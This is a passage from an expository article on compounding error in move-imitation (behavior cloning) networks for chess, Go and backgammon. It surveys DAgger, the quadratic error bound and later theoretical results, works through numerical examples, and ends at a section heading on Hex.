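# Compounding errors in game networks trained to imitate moves

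## Move-imitation networks and the positions they learn from

A move-imitation network is a neural network that learns a board game, usually chess or Go, from recorded games. It takes in a position and predicts the move that a player or program chose there, and training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the records more often. Researchers call this method behavior cloning, and they call the player or program that supplies the moves the expert. Such a network can play respectably without having played any games in training, but it can also make moves that a beginner would avoid. A common explanation is compounding error, in which the network's own games drift into positions that are rare in the records, where one mistake makes the next more likely. Researchers disagree about how much of the blundering this explains.

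In *SL vs RL*, a thread he opened on the TalkChess programmers' forum in April 2019, Chris Whittington described a problem with a chess network trained on recorded games. (SL is supervised learning, from labeled examples; RL is reinforcement learning, from success and failure.) In the positions he described, a black queen had just given check on a square where White could capture it for free. By his rough figures, the network gave the king's escape moves ordinary probabilities, around 0.25 and 0.12, but gave the winning capture only about 0.005. He had seen this often enough to look into it. Without an experiment to support the explanation, he guessed that sensible games, between people or between programs, almost never contain a queen that gives check where it can be captured for free, so training had never taught the network to favor the capture. Another forum member, also without an experiment,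 suspected that the network's probabilities were too concentrated on a few moves in general.

The list of probabilities is the network's policy. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the AlphaGo paper, writes it as p(a|s), the probability of each possible move a in position s. Each training position also has a label, the target for the network's output. In behavior cloning, the label is the recorded move. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the penalty for one position as −ln p(a|s), where a is the recorded move. The penalty is 5.3 when the network gives a correct capture a probability of 0.005, and 1.4 when it gives a correct move a probability of 0.25. Training minimizes the average penalty over the whole data set. Suppose one training position in a million has a hanging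 queen that gives check. If the network gives the correct capture a probability of 0.005 in all of these positions, the average penalty rises by only about five millionths, so training does little to correct the error.

A raw network plays its most probable move, but Whittington's program ran a search, which tries out future moves before choosing one. The policy decided which moves the search tried first. In the rule that Silver and colleagues describe, the search follows the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus proportional to p/(1+n), where p is the policy's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. If the estimated values are equal, a king move at 0.25 stays ahead of the untried capture at 0.005 until the search has tried the king move 49 times. A small search may never try the capture. The program therefore gave these absurd checks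 itself, because its search never tried taking the queen. Whittington added 0.005 to every probability before the search used it, a fix he called a kludge. By the same formula, this cuts the 49 tries to about 25.

His explanation depends on the position distribution, meaning how often each position arises when a given player plays. Recorded games have the distribution of the people or programs that played them, and the network's own games have a different one. This difference is called covariate shift when the right move in each position stays the same. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, although the shift there does not come from play. They took positions from human games on the website Lichess and labeled them with the chess engine Stockfish. They trained one network on the positions at their natural frequencies,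 so common openings recurred constantly, and another on the same collection with every distinct position equally likely. On a test set that also counted each position once, the first network picked Stockfish's best move 48.2% of the time and the second 63.0%. Training on positions from the learner's own play, called on-policy data, is the obvious way to bring the training distribution closer to the one the learner will meet.

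### Three kinds of unfamiliar position

Only 14.7% of the boards in Ruoss and colleagues' main test set also occurred in training, mostly from the first few moves, yet their networks still played strong chess. A new position does little harm if it resembles thousands of old ones. The unfamiliar positions that cause concern are of types that the training records lack, and they can arise in at least three separate ways.

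A network's own mistakes can lead it to positions that rarely appear in its training data. Santana describes a learner that departs slightly from the expert, reaches a position the expert seldom visited, chooses worse there because it has little data, and so moves further away. For example, a network that copies grandmasters might drop a pawn in an opening where no grandmaster does, and then have to defend a game unlike most of those it learned from. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is designed to address this problem by having the expert supply the right move for positions the learner itself reached.

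An opponent's strange move can also take a network that has made no mistake into a position unlike those it learned from. The hanging queen is an example, since the side that must reply has done nothing wrong. Any search meets such positions all the time, because it has to refute bad moves that no strong player would make. The Go programmer Rémi Coulom replied to Whittington that self-play, in which the learner trains on games against itself, has the same problem.

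Ruoss and colleagues tested how well their network's skill carried over to Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on each player's home rank start in a shuffled order. Even if both sides play perfectly, the positions will differ from those in the training data of a network trained only on standard chess. Weak play in Fischer random chess is therefore poor evidence for compounding error, because the unfamiliar positions don't come from earlier mistakes. Strong play also wouldn't prove that the network takes queens its opponent leaves open to capture.

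### Who chose the positions and who supplied the labels

Anyone building a training set must choose which positions to include and how to label them, and people discussing imitation often attribute the effects of one choice to the other. Maia, the chess network McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) describe in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, learned from the games of ordinary Lichess players. One of its outputs predicts the player's next move. The other, the value output, predicts the chance of winning and is trained on the game's result. Ruoss and colleagues also used Lichess games, but their data set, ChessBench, uses Stockfish's evaluations as labels instead of the players' moves.

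AlphaGo's developers trained a first policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go server, with the human's move as the label, and tried to train a value network on the results of KGS games. A second policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, also plays itself, but it uses search to choose its moves, and its network learns to predict the distribution of moves that the search produced. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network, Leela-CF, on a fixed collection of such games from a Leela run whose strength had leveled off. Both the positions and the search results used as labels therefore came from an expert player.

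| Who chose the positions | Label: the players' own moves | Label: an engine or search | Label: the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | AlphaGo's first policy network | Leela-CF | AlphaGo's first value network |
| Ordinary players | Maia's move output | ChessBench networks | Maia's value output |
| The network itself | none | Leela Chess Zero | AlphaGo's second policy network |

One cell of the table is empty because a network that copies its own moves has nothing to learn from them. The rows are also less distinct than they look. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that KGS games come from players of varying rank, with more from the lower dan grades (the dan ladder ranks strong Go players). They gave their network the player's rank as an extra input so that they could have it predict a strong player's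 move. Leela's self-play positions come from the network together with its search, which is a much stronger player than the raw network, so they are not necessarily the positions that the raw network would reach through its own mistakes.

The labels also measure different things. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) separates a position's value when people of a certain kind play on from its value under best play. The result of an amateur game is evidence about the first value, and Stockfish's score is evidence about the second. An unsound sacrifice may look good by the first measure and bad by the second. Game results also give little information about each position, since every position in a game has the same label. AlphaGo's first value network memorized game outcomes, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and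 colleagues switched to 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the errors became 0.226 and 0.234. I don't think this shows that self-play positions are better, because the switch also stopped positions from sharing a game.

### Measuring play

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of test positions in which the network's top choice is the expert's move. Agreement cannot reach 100% because many positions have several best moves. Monroe and colleagues add that Leela's self-play is partly random, so even a perfect imitator would miss some of its moves. Agreement also depends on whose moves the network is compared with. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, matched the moves of Lichess players only 33–41% of the time, while Maia at its best matched them over 52% of the time.

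Some networks are meant to reproduce the moves a player of a given strength would choose, including mistakes, an aim described in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026). Blunders are hard to reproduce because, according to *Otter* (2026), a model of human chess, they are rare and carry little weight in the training penalty. The network therefore predicts a sensible move even where the player went badly wrong.

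A second measure is how much a move lowers the player's chance of winning. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues convert the score c into a percentage chance of winning with the formula 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)). The conversion matters because the same loss in centipawns can have very different effects. Losing a queen, roughly 900 centipawns, takes a player in a level game from 50% to about 3.5%, but a player who was 1,800 centipawns ahead still has over 96%. *Maia-2* (2024), a successor to Maia, grades human moves by the loss in winning chances. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. By the formula above, that is a little over a pawn from a level position, though they used a table of actual results instead. The blunder rate is the share of moves that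 are blunders.

Elo rates players by their results. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, and a 230-point lead about 79%. A player's rating also depends on the opponents. On Lichess, the largest ChessBench network earned 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the two pools of players are hard to compare and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely.

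A network can often agree with recorded moves and still play poorly. The Go network of Maddison and colleagues chose the recorded move in 55% of positions, about as often as one of the authors, a 6 dan player, who matched 52% on a small sample. Yet without search it won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a search program that Silver and colleagues rated at 2 dan. Networks with similar agreement can also differ greatly in strength. Ruoss and colleagues compared a network that copied Stockfish's best move with one that predicted Stockfish's score for each position a legal move could lead to. Agreement was 56.7% for the first and 58.5% for the second, but the second was 257 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of about 81% against the first.

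Measuring how often a network agrees with expert moves treats every miss the same, whether the network chose an equally good move or gave away a queen. Usually the miss is harmless. Maddison and colleagues found that the expert's move was among their Go network's top ten choices in 94% of positions. But *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) describes its network as below human level because a human expert would practically always find another expert's move within 40 guesses, and the network sometimes did not.

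Because games are long, even rare blunders affect many of them. If a network blunders on one move in a hundred, and the blunders are independent, about a third of its 40-move games contain at least one, while agreement drops by at most one percentage point. The strong players who reviewed the ChessBench network's games saw a similar pattern. The network often agreed with Stockfish, and it lost most of its lost games against bots because of one tactical blunder that the opponent refuted. In one game, it took a pawn with its bishop and then lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. The players' assessment was qualitative and did not include a count.

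The remaining difficulty is that test positions normally come from the same kind of games as the training positions, so the test also lacks any kind of position missing from the records. A network with Whittington's blind spot could score as well on such a test as one without it, because the hanging queen would almost never come up.

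## The view that the network fails because it never trained on its own positions

On one view, compounding error causes most of a network's blunders, because the network never trained on the positions that its own mistakes lead to. If this is right, training on more expert games will help little, since they mostly contain the kinds of positions the network already handles.

The idea comes from robotics. Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) traces it to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on a vehicle that used a small neural network to turn camera images into steering angles. A driver who stays in the middle of the road gives the network almost no examples of what to do at the edge. Sooner or later the network steers slightly wrong, and the next image looks unlike most of those it learned from.

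### Evidence from driving and jumping games

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) tested the idea in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A person steered, and a simple linear controller learned to turn each image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, into a steering position. Extra laps by the person did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. The controller was also trained with DAgger, in which it drove while the person supplied the right steering for the resulting images. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each, it no longer fell off.

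Bagnell considers two other explanations and finds evidence against both. A linear controller was adequate for the task, so the controller was not too simple. Its errors on images held back from training were close to its errors on the training images, which suggests it had not memorized them. With the same number of labeled images, the controller that learned from the person's laps fell three or four times a lap, while the DAgger controller almost never fell. A person supplied the labels in both cases, so the difference came from who chose the positions. This is the cleanest evidence for the view, although a linear steering rule is very different from a chess network.

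Ross and colleagues found something similar in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly. A controller trained only on the planner's games often got Mario stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so the controller had not learned how to get free. Training on more of the planner's games did not help. Controllers that trained on positions from their own play did learn to get free, and the best DAgger version covered 3,030 units on stages with an average length of 4,200 to 4,300.

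A third test, on handwriting, showed a much smaller effect. A program read words one letter at a time, using the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous letter. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with correct previous letters, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that the program's earlier guesses affect only a small part of its next input. Chess moves vary a lot in how much they change later positions. Losing a queen affects the rest of the game, but the other pieces are still where they were, and much of what the network learned about them may still apply.

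### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the harm from imitation errors. Suppose a game lasts T moves, each move receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the positions in the expert's games. Then the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. If the learner's own games contained the same positions as the expert's, it would make Tε errors, and the bound would be Tε.

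The proof is short. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, give a version that goes roughly as follows:

1. Take games that the expert plays. On average, each contains Tε positions where the learner would have chosen a different move. The probability that a game contains at least one such position is therefore at most Tε.
2. In all the other games, the learner would have made exactly the expert's moves. These games come up just as often when the learner plays, so it departs from the expert in at most a share Tε of its own games.
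3. A game in which the learner departs can cost at most 1 on each of T moves, or T in total. Multiplying T by Tε gives T²ε.

The bound uses a worst-case assumption about what the learner does after its first departure, so it is an upper limit on the loss. A learner that recovers well could have a much smaller loss.

Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that in some problems a learner with error rate ε loses an amount that grows as T²ε. For example, in a 40-move game, a learner might get the first move wrong 40% of the time but copy the expert in every later position the expert reaches. Its error rate on the expert's positions, averaged over the 40 moves, is 1%. If a wrong first move ruins every move of the game, the average loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16, which equals T²ε, so no general bound that uses only T and ε can be lower.

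But a tight bound doesn't mean that behavior cloning will produce a learner that reaches it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, a learner that clones the expert loses nothing after seeing a single expert game. The example works only because Ross and Bagnell assume an error rate without asking how a learner trained on data would come to have it.

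The bound also falls to zero if the learner never disagrees with the expert, but more training can't achieve this when the learner is unable to copy the expert everywhere. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study such learners, for example a robot whose body or sensors differ from the expert's. They argue that such a learner has to interact with its environment because it must make some mistakes. A raw network that copies a searching engine may be in a similar position, because the engine's choice can depend on a long sequence of captures that the network lacks the capacity to calculate.

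### Forty moves at a 1% error rate

The size of the effect depends on how much the error rate rises after a mistake. Suppose three networks each choose a wrong move in 1% of the positions experts reach, so all three would score 99% on an agreement test on expert games. In their own 40-move games, each has a 1% error rate until its first mistake. After that, the first network stays at 1%, the second has a 5% error rate for the rest of the game, and the third gets every remaining move wrong.

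For the network whose rate never changes, the expected number of errors is 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 per game. The other two sums need the probability of at least one error, which is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.331, and the average number of moves that remain after the first error. The first error falls on move t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and 40 − t moves then remain. Multiplying these and adding over all 40 moves gives 6.90, counting error-free games as zero. The expected number of errors is then:

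- 0.331 + 0.05 × 6.90 = 0.68 if the rate rises to 5%;
- 0.331 + 6.90 = 7.2 if every later move is wrong.

Rajaraman and colleagues use the sum for a learner that gets completely lost to explain where the quadratic growth comes from. The growth shows up when the game is twice as long:

| After the first error | Expected errors in 40 moves | Expected errors in 80 moves |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate stays at 1% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
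| The error rate rises to 5% | 0.68 | 1.79 |
| Every later move is wrong | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Ceiling from the bound, T²ε | 16 | 64 |

Doubling a game's length from 40 to 80 moves doubles the expected number of errors if the error rate stays at 1%, but multiplies it by 3.5 if every move after the first error is wrong. That factor approaches 4 when errors are very rare. If the rate instead rises from 1% to 5% after the first error, a 40-move game has only about 0.28 more errors on average than it would at a constant 1%. Under all three assumptions, 67% of 40-move games contain no errors, so compounding can only add errors to the remaining third.

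A mistake also need not affect the rest of the game. Bagnell suggests reading T as the length of time over which a mistake can spread, instead of the number of moves. A misplaced knight might lead to unfamiliar positions for five moves before the position becomes ordinary again. If the network gets all five moves wrong, each original error causes at most five more, and the total over 40 moves is at most 0.40 × 6 = 2.4. That is a third of the total if the network never recovered.

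### How much one wrong move costs

Ross and colleagues give a second bound, which depends on the problem's recoverability, meaning how easily the expert could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert plays on from there. If the learner has an error rate ε on the positions it reaches itself, its extra cost over T moves is at most uTε.

To see why, imagine a series of 40-move games. The expert makes every move in the first game. In the second, the network makes the first move and the expert makes the other 39. The network then makes the first two moves, then the first three, and so on until it plays the whole game alone. Each new game gives the network one more move, in a position it reached by itself. If the network disagrees with the expert on that move, the cost rises by at most u. The chance of disagreement averages ε over the 40 added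 moves, so the total increase is at most 40uε.

The ε in T²ε is the network's error rate on positions from the expert's games, which anyone with the records can measure. The ε in uTε is its error rate on positions from its own games, which may be much higher. A network that errs on 1% of expert positions and 10% of its own gets no benefit from a small u until training lowers the 10%, as DAgger is meant to do.

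In theory, DAgger can help most when u is small, meaning that mistakes are easy to repair. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound on DAgger's loss that is proportional to u times the length of the game and shrinks as the amount of data grows. If the expert can recover from any mistake with a small fixed loss, the bound grows only linearly with the length of the game. In the worst case, u is as large as the game is long, and the bound grows quadratically, as it does for behavior cloning.

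In chess, u, the largest loss that any move could cause in any position the network reaches, depends on the opponent. It can be measured in points, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. Against a strong opponent, losing a queen in a level game lowers the expected score by about 0.47 points (winning chances fall from 50% to about 3.5%), even if Stockfish plays the rest of the game. In a winning position, a mistake can lose almost the whole point, so u is close to its maximum of 1 against a strong opponent.

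An expert who loses a queen against a beginner may still win, because the beginner will probably give material back. The loss might lower the expert's expected score only from 0.99 to 0.90, for example. But a beginner's strange moves also take the network to unfamiliar positions, where it could blunder more often, even if each blunder does less harm.

For real chess networks, uTε is a very loose bound if ε counts every disagreement. The ChessBench network that copied Stockfish's best move disagreed with it in 43% of test positions. If it did the same in its own games, it would disagree about 17 times in 40 moves. At 0.47 points each, it would lose 8 points in a game worth one. The bound is so loose because most of these disagreements lose little or nothing. The step-by-step argument still works if one replaces u with the average loss from the moves the network actually chooses. For example,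 0.40 blunders per game at 0.47 points each come to 0.19 points, if the other disagreements lose nothing.

Compounding should matter most after mistakes that leave the result undecided but lead to unfamiliar positions, such as losing a pawn or weakening the king. When a mistake is easy to repair, the expert can return to familiar positions, and a network that learns to do the same can avoid a long run of errors. Later mistakes also hardly affect the result if the first one has already decided the game.

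### A backgammon network from 1987

A backgammon network had a shortage of useful positions before Ross and Bagnell proved their bound. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll. Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the legal moves in each position from −100 to +100. The network learned to predict his scores and played the move with the highest predicted score. A program listed the legal moves, so the network did not need to learn the rules.

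In positions from ordinary play, a few principles came up often and others that mattered just as much came up rarely. The network overlearned the common principles and did not learn the rare ones at all. Tesauro and Sejnowski therefore removed some of the repetitive positions and designed new ones to illustrate the principles it had missed. They report that this was necessary to reach an advanced level, but their results table does not include a network trained on ordinary positions alone, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The number of positions seems to have mattered less. With one layer of 24 hidden units, a network trained on 1,600 positions won 58% of its games against Gammontool, a conventional program, and one trained on the full set won 57%, each with a margin of 5 points.

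This supports the idea that a record of ordinary games can lack important positions, but it doesn't show that the network's own mistakes led it to the missing ones. A principle can be rare in ordinary play for other reasons, and the people who filled the gap designed positions instead of taking them from the network's games.

Tesauro also played 20 games against one of the later networks. The network won 11 to 9, but his analysis suggested that it had been lucky:

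| Games | Number | Network's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No serious mistake by the network | 11 | 6 |
| At least one serious blunder by the network | 9 | 5 |

Tesauro and Sejnowski compare the blunders to dropping a piece in chess, which they describe as nearly always fatal against a good opponent. In backgammon, the dice leave some chance of winning. They judged that the network would normally win only one or two of the nine games with a blunder, which would give it seven or eight wins out of 20, or 35–40%. By that estimate, at least one blunder in a game lowered the network's chance of winning from about 55% to somewhere between 11% and 22%. So even with dice, mistakes were expensive. (This isn't quite u, because the network played on after its blunders instead of handing over to an expert.)

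The match does not test whether errors compound, because Tesauro and Sejnowski counted the games with at least one blunder but did not report whether a blunder was more likely after an earlier one. If blunders came independently and at the same rate in every game, a network that blundered in 9 of 20 games would make about 12 blunders in total, an average of about 1.3 in each of those 9 games. A much higher total would suggest that blunders came in clusters, which could mean either that one blunder led to others or that some games were harder. Separating these explanations would require comparing the network's error rate before and after its first blunder in positions of similar difficulty.

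Tesauro and Sejnowski report that the network's blunders fell into clear categories and that they could explain why it made them. They expected a reasonable number of hand-made examples to fix many of the obvious blunders. Subtler mistakes came from a lack of sophisticated knowledge, such as timing, and they doubted that a few examples could teach it.

Tesauro and Sejnowski traced at least one systematic mistake to how they had encoded the board, not to the choice of positions. The network tended to pile up pieces on certain points (a point is one of the 24 triangles that pieces land on). One input unit switched on both when a move made a valuable new point and when a move changed the number of pieces on a point the player already held, so the network learned to overvalue piling up because it shared a signal with making points. The piling up stopped once they used separate units. Judging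 by the moves alone, it would have been hard to tell this mistake from one caused by positions missing from the training data.

### When even the expert's help is not enough

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any learner can do with N expert games of T moves each, when there are S possible positions. They prove that in some problems the loss must be at least proportional to ST²/N, up to a maximum of about T. In the worst case, no learner can avoid this quadratic growth in T, even if it can play N games itself and ask the expert for the right move in every position it reaches.

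The proof uses a game that contains a dead end. In every other position, any move except the expert's sends the learner to the dead end, where it earns nothing for the rest of the game. At each move, the learner has a roughly S/N chance of facing a position it has not seen and having to guess. The probability that it has reached the dead end by move t is roughly St/N, and summing this over T moves gives a total proportional to ST²/N. Asking the expert doesn't help, because there is nothing useful to learn in the dead end. The learner gets the most information by following the expert's advice at every move, but this produces the same data as a recorded expert game, so in this worst case DAgger cannot improve on behavior cloning.

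This result is consistent with the more hopeful results about asking the expert. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) cites earlier proofs that a learner that can question the expert may need far less data than one that only has recordings, if the expert can recover from mistakes with little extra loss. In the dead-end game, no one can recover, and an early mistake ruins nearly the whole game, so u is close to T.

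The growth is slower if the learner knows the transitions, meaning the probability of each next position after each move. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method, MIMIC-MD, that splits the expert's games into two halves. In every position that occurs in one half, the learner copies the expert exactly. For the remaining positions, it uses the other half to estimate which positions the expert tends to reach in games that leave the familiar ones. It then chooses moves that reach those positions about as often, and it needs the transitions to calculate where its moves lead. The loss is at most proportional to ST^1.5/N. For 40 moves, replacing T² with T^1.5 reduces the growth factor from 1,600 to about 253, though the constants may differ.

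Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no method can improve on T^1.5 in general, even with known transitions. They compare the learner to a driver who has left the road. A driver who knows where each turn of the wheel leads can work out a way back, so an early mistake need not ruin the rest of the trip. They also find a case in which the loss does not grow with the length of the game, but it requires a perfect expert, a reward that comes only at the end, and a problem with only three states. Chess also has its reward at the end, but it has vastly more positions, and its recorded players are not perfect.

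The rules of chess give the learner only part of the information these results require. They determine the position after the learner's own move, but the next position it has to play also depends on the opponent's reply, so the learner would need to know how the opponent chooses moves. An approximate model of the opponent might be enough, since Rajaraman and colleagues show that MIMIC-MD still works with approximate transitions, at some extra loss. Ordinary behavior cloning would not benefit from such a model, because it uses the recorded moves and does not calculate where a different move would lead, even when that would take only a few lines of code.

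The number of positions also limits what the theorem implies for game networks. Tesauro and Sejnowski put the number of possible backgammon positions at about 10²⁰. With a million expert games, S/N would be about 10¹⁴, and the lower bound would reach its maximum, a loss on nearly every move. The theorem covers even problems where knowing the right move in one position doesn't help to find the right move in another. Tesauro and Sejnowski's network had only 3,202 training positions and still beat Gammontool in most of its games, so what it learned from those positions must have carried over to many others.

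## The view that better labels and more data are enough

Tesauro and Sejnowski's backgammon network learned from a few thousand positions and still played well in many others. This suggests that move-imitation networks may blunder because their labels carry too little information and they have seen too few examples. On this view, they have no special need for positions from their own play. Support comes from the way games are scored, from experiments with different labels, and from a strong chess network trained only on positions from other players' games.

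### A game has only one result

The quadratic bound T²ε sums a penalty over every move, but a chess game has a single result, worth at most one point. A network that blunders thirty times therefore loses no more points than one that loses after a single blunder.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same move in the same position. The proof of the quadratic bound shows that the network departs from such an expert in at most a fraction Tε of its games. Departing can lower its score in a game by at most one point, and in the other games it plays exactly as the expert would, so its expected loss is at most Tε.

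For the earlier network, which has a 1% error rate and gets every move wrong after its first error, doubling the game from 40 to 80 moves multiplies the expected number of errors by 3.5. But the probability of at least one error rises only from 33% to 55%, so the most the network can lose on average rises from 0.33 to 0.55 points, a factor of 1.7. The damage to the result can't grow quadratically with the length of the game, even when the number of errors does.

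This limits the harm from compounding errors but doesn't show that they are rare. How well a network plays after a mistake can still matter a great deal. A network that departs from the expert in a third of its games might lose 0.33 points per game if it always loses those games, or 0.01 if it nearly always recovers.

### Why longer games need not require more expert games

Foster, Block and Misra asked in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* how many expert games a learner needs. In the older analysis, the learner's error rate per move shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n expert games, and multiplying that rate by T, the number of moves in a game, gives the loss for a game worth one point. The extra labels in longer games don't always lower the error rate, because positions from the same game depend on one another.

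Foster and colleagues avoid the multiplication by T by treating each game as a single example. Behavior cloning usually minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is a penalty of −ln p(a|s) for each recorded move. Adding the penalties over a game gives −ln of the product of the probabilities, which is the probability that the network would choose all the expert's moves in that game. Training therefore searches for the network most likely to have produced the recorded games in full.

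Standard statistical results then limit the squared Hellinger distance between the network's games and the expert's. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. With N candidate networks and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, it is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n, which does not contain T. If the expert is deterministic and a game is worth one point, the expected loss is at most four times this distance. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the probability of at least one disagreement is the same in the expert's games and in the learner's own, so switching between them adds no extra factor.

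Combining the two results gives a loss of at most 8 ln(2N/δ)/n. With a million candidates (N) and a 5% chance of failure (δ), 14,000 expert games (n) are enough to keep the loss to about 0.01 points, whether a game lasts 40 moves or 400.

The result assumes that one of the candidates plays exactly like the expert. It also assumes that the set of candidates does not become more complex as games get longer. This is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights on every move, but not for a learner with a separate network for move 1, move 2 and so on. The number of expert games needed for a given loss then grows with T as follows:

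| | Same network on every move | Separate network for each move number |
|---|---|---|
| One result per game | No growth | T |
| A payoff on every move | T | T² |

A chess network falls in the top left cell, while the quadratic lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved applies to the bottom right cell, so the two results do not conflict.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for a real chess network. If N counts every setting of 9 million 16-bit parameters, ln N is about 100 million, and the bound would fall below one point only after some 800 million games. Trained networks evidently need far fewer games than this crude count implies. But the theorem's conclusion that game length alone doesn't have to make imitation harder still applies.

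Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game BeamRider, with between 50 and 500 steps per episode. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1. For a given number of expert episodes, the loss was about the same at every length for the walker, and slightly smaller in longer episodes of BeamRider. The loss grew with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, but longer strings also required a more complex expert. In all these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so it could copy the expert exactly. A raw network that imitates a search program may not be able to do this.

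The choice of training loss matters less if training succeeds perfectly. A learner that matches every recorded move gets a similar guarantee even if training only counts wrong moves. If it gets a small fraction of moves wrong, the loss in performance can again grow with T. The guarantee for logarithmic loss tolerates imperfect training better, but it depends on the total shortfall over a game, which still grows with the game's length if the network falls short by a fixed amount on every move.

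### When asking the expert still helps

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of questioning the expert can improve on their result for every set of candidates, even if mistakes are easy to repair. They give several special cases where questions help. In one, the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but the right second move is easy to learn. Something similar could happen with a grandmaster who chooses among hundreds of openings for reasons that are hard to predict. A learner with only recordings must reproduce the whole pattern, while one that can ask questions may play any opening and ask how to continue.

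In another case, the expert never visits a position that would reveal which of two strategies it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there and asks the expert finds out at once, but DAgger gains nothing because it does not seek out informative positions. The paper acknowledges that these examples are artificial and says that questioning the expert probably helps in practice for reasons that current theory describes too coarsely.

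Later work has looked for those reasons by changing the assumptions. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures labeling effort in single positions instead of whole games. In its method, STAGGER, the learner plays, the expert labels one position from that play with a move, and the learner is updated. Behavior cloning uses T labels for every game, many of them for closely related positions. STAGGER needs fewer labels than cloning if the expert can recover from a wrong move with little loss. The right unit depends on the expert. Recorded human games already include a move for every position, but an engine needs computing time for each new label.

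In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that some candidate network can copy the expert exactly. They show that training with logarithmic loss may then choose a network whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about T times that of the best candidate, where T is the number of moves in the game. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001, the trained network's could be around 0.04 in a 40-move game, ignoring constants. The error therefore depends on game length again, and more data of the same kind does not remove that dependence.

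Asking the expert about the learner's own positions is not a complete remedy either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate penalty for each move can multiply its error by a factor proportional to T, even if it questions the expert. Another procedure avoids this in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study learners that cannot copy the expert. In their approach, the learner infers a reward from the expert's games and then practices to increase it, starting from positions in those games instead of the usual starting position. This greatly reduces the amount of practice needed.

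*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct reply to this view. It considers an expert whose intended move is replaced by a random one with probability η, and a learner that tries to play as well as the expert would without these slips. A learner with only recorded games can need a number of them that grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of moves, even if it knows how the slips arise. At a slip rate of 5%, this factor is about 9 for 40 moves and 67 for 80. At 20%, it is nearly 12,000 for 40 moves.

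A slip in a recorded game changes all the later positions. At a 5% slip rate, only 13% of 40-move games contain no slip, so the learner may get little information from the recordings about the late positions of a well-played game. If the learner plays and the expert only gives advice, a slip by the expert makes one label wrong but does not affect the rest of the game. The number of games needed then grows at most polynomially with the game length T. For a deterministic expert, it need not grow at all under some conditions on the slips.

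Sriraman and colleagues tested this with small language models that added 31 numbers step by step. At each step the expert had a 20% chance of making an error, and after its first error all its output was random. Cloning learned nothing from this expert. Two standard methods that train on the learner's own output also failed, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Only the new variants succeeded. Unlike the standard methods, they have the learner always produce its most probable output during training. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

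Like a noisy expert, human chess players mix good moves with slips, but after a mistake they keep looking for good moves instead of moving at random. The rest of the game therefore remains useful for training, and ordinary chess records probably don't approach the exponential worst case. A builder can also remove many of the slips from the labels by keeping the positions and using an engine to find the right moves.

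### Two kinds of label in Hex

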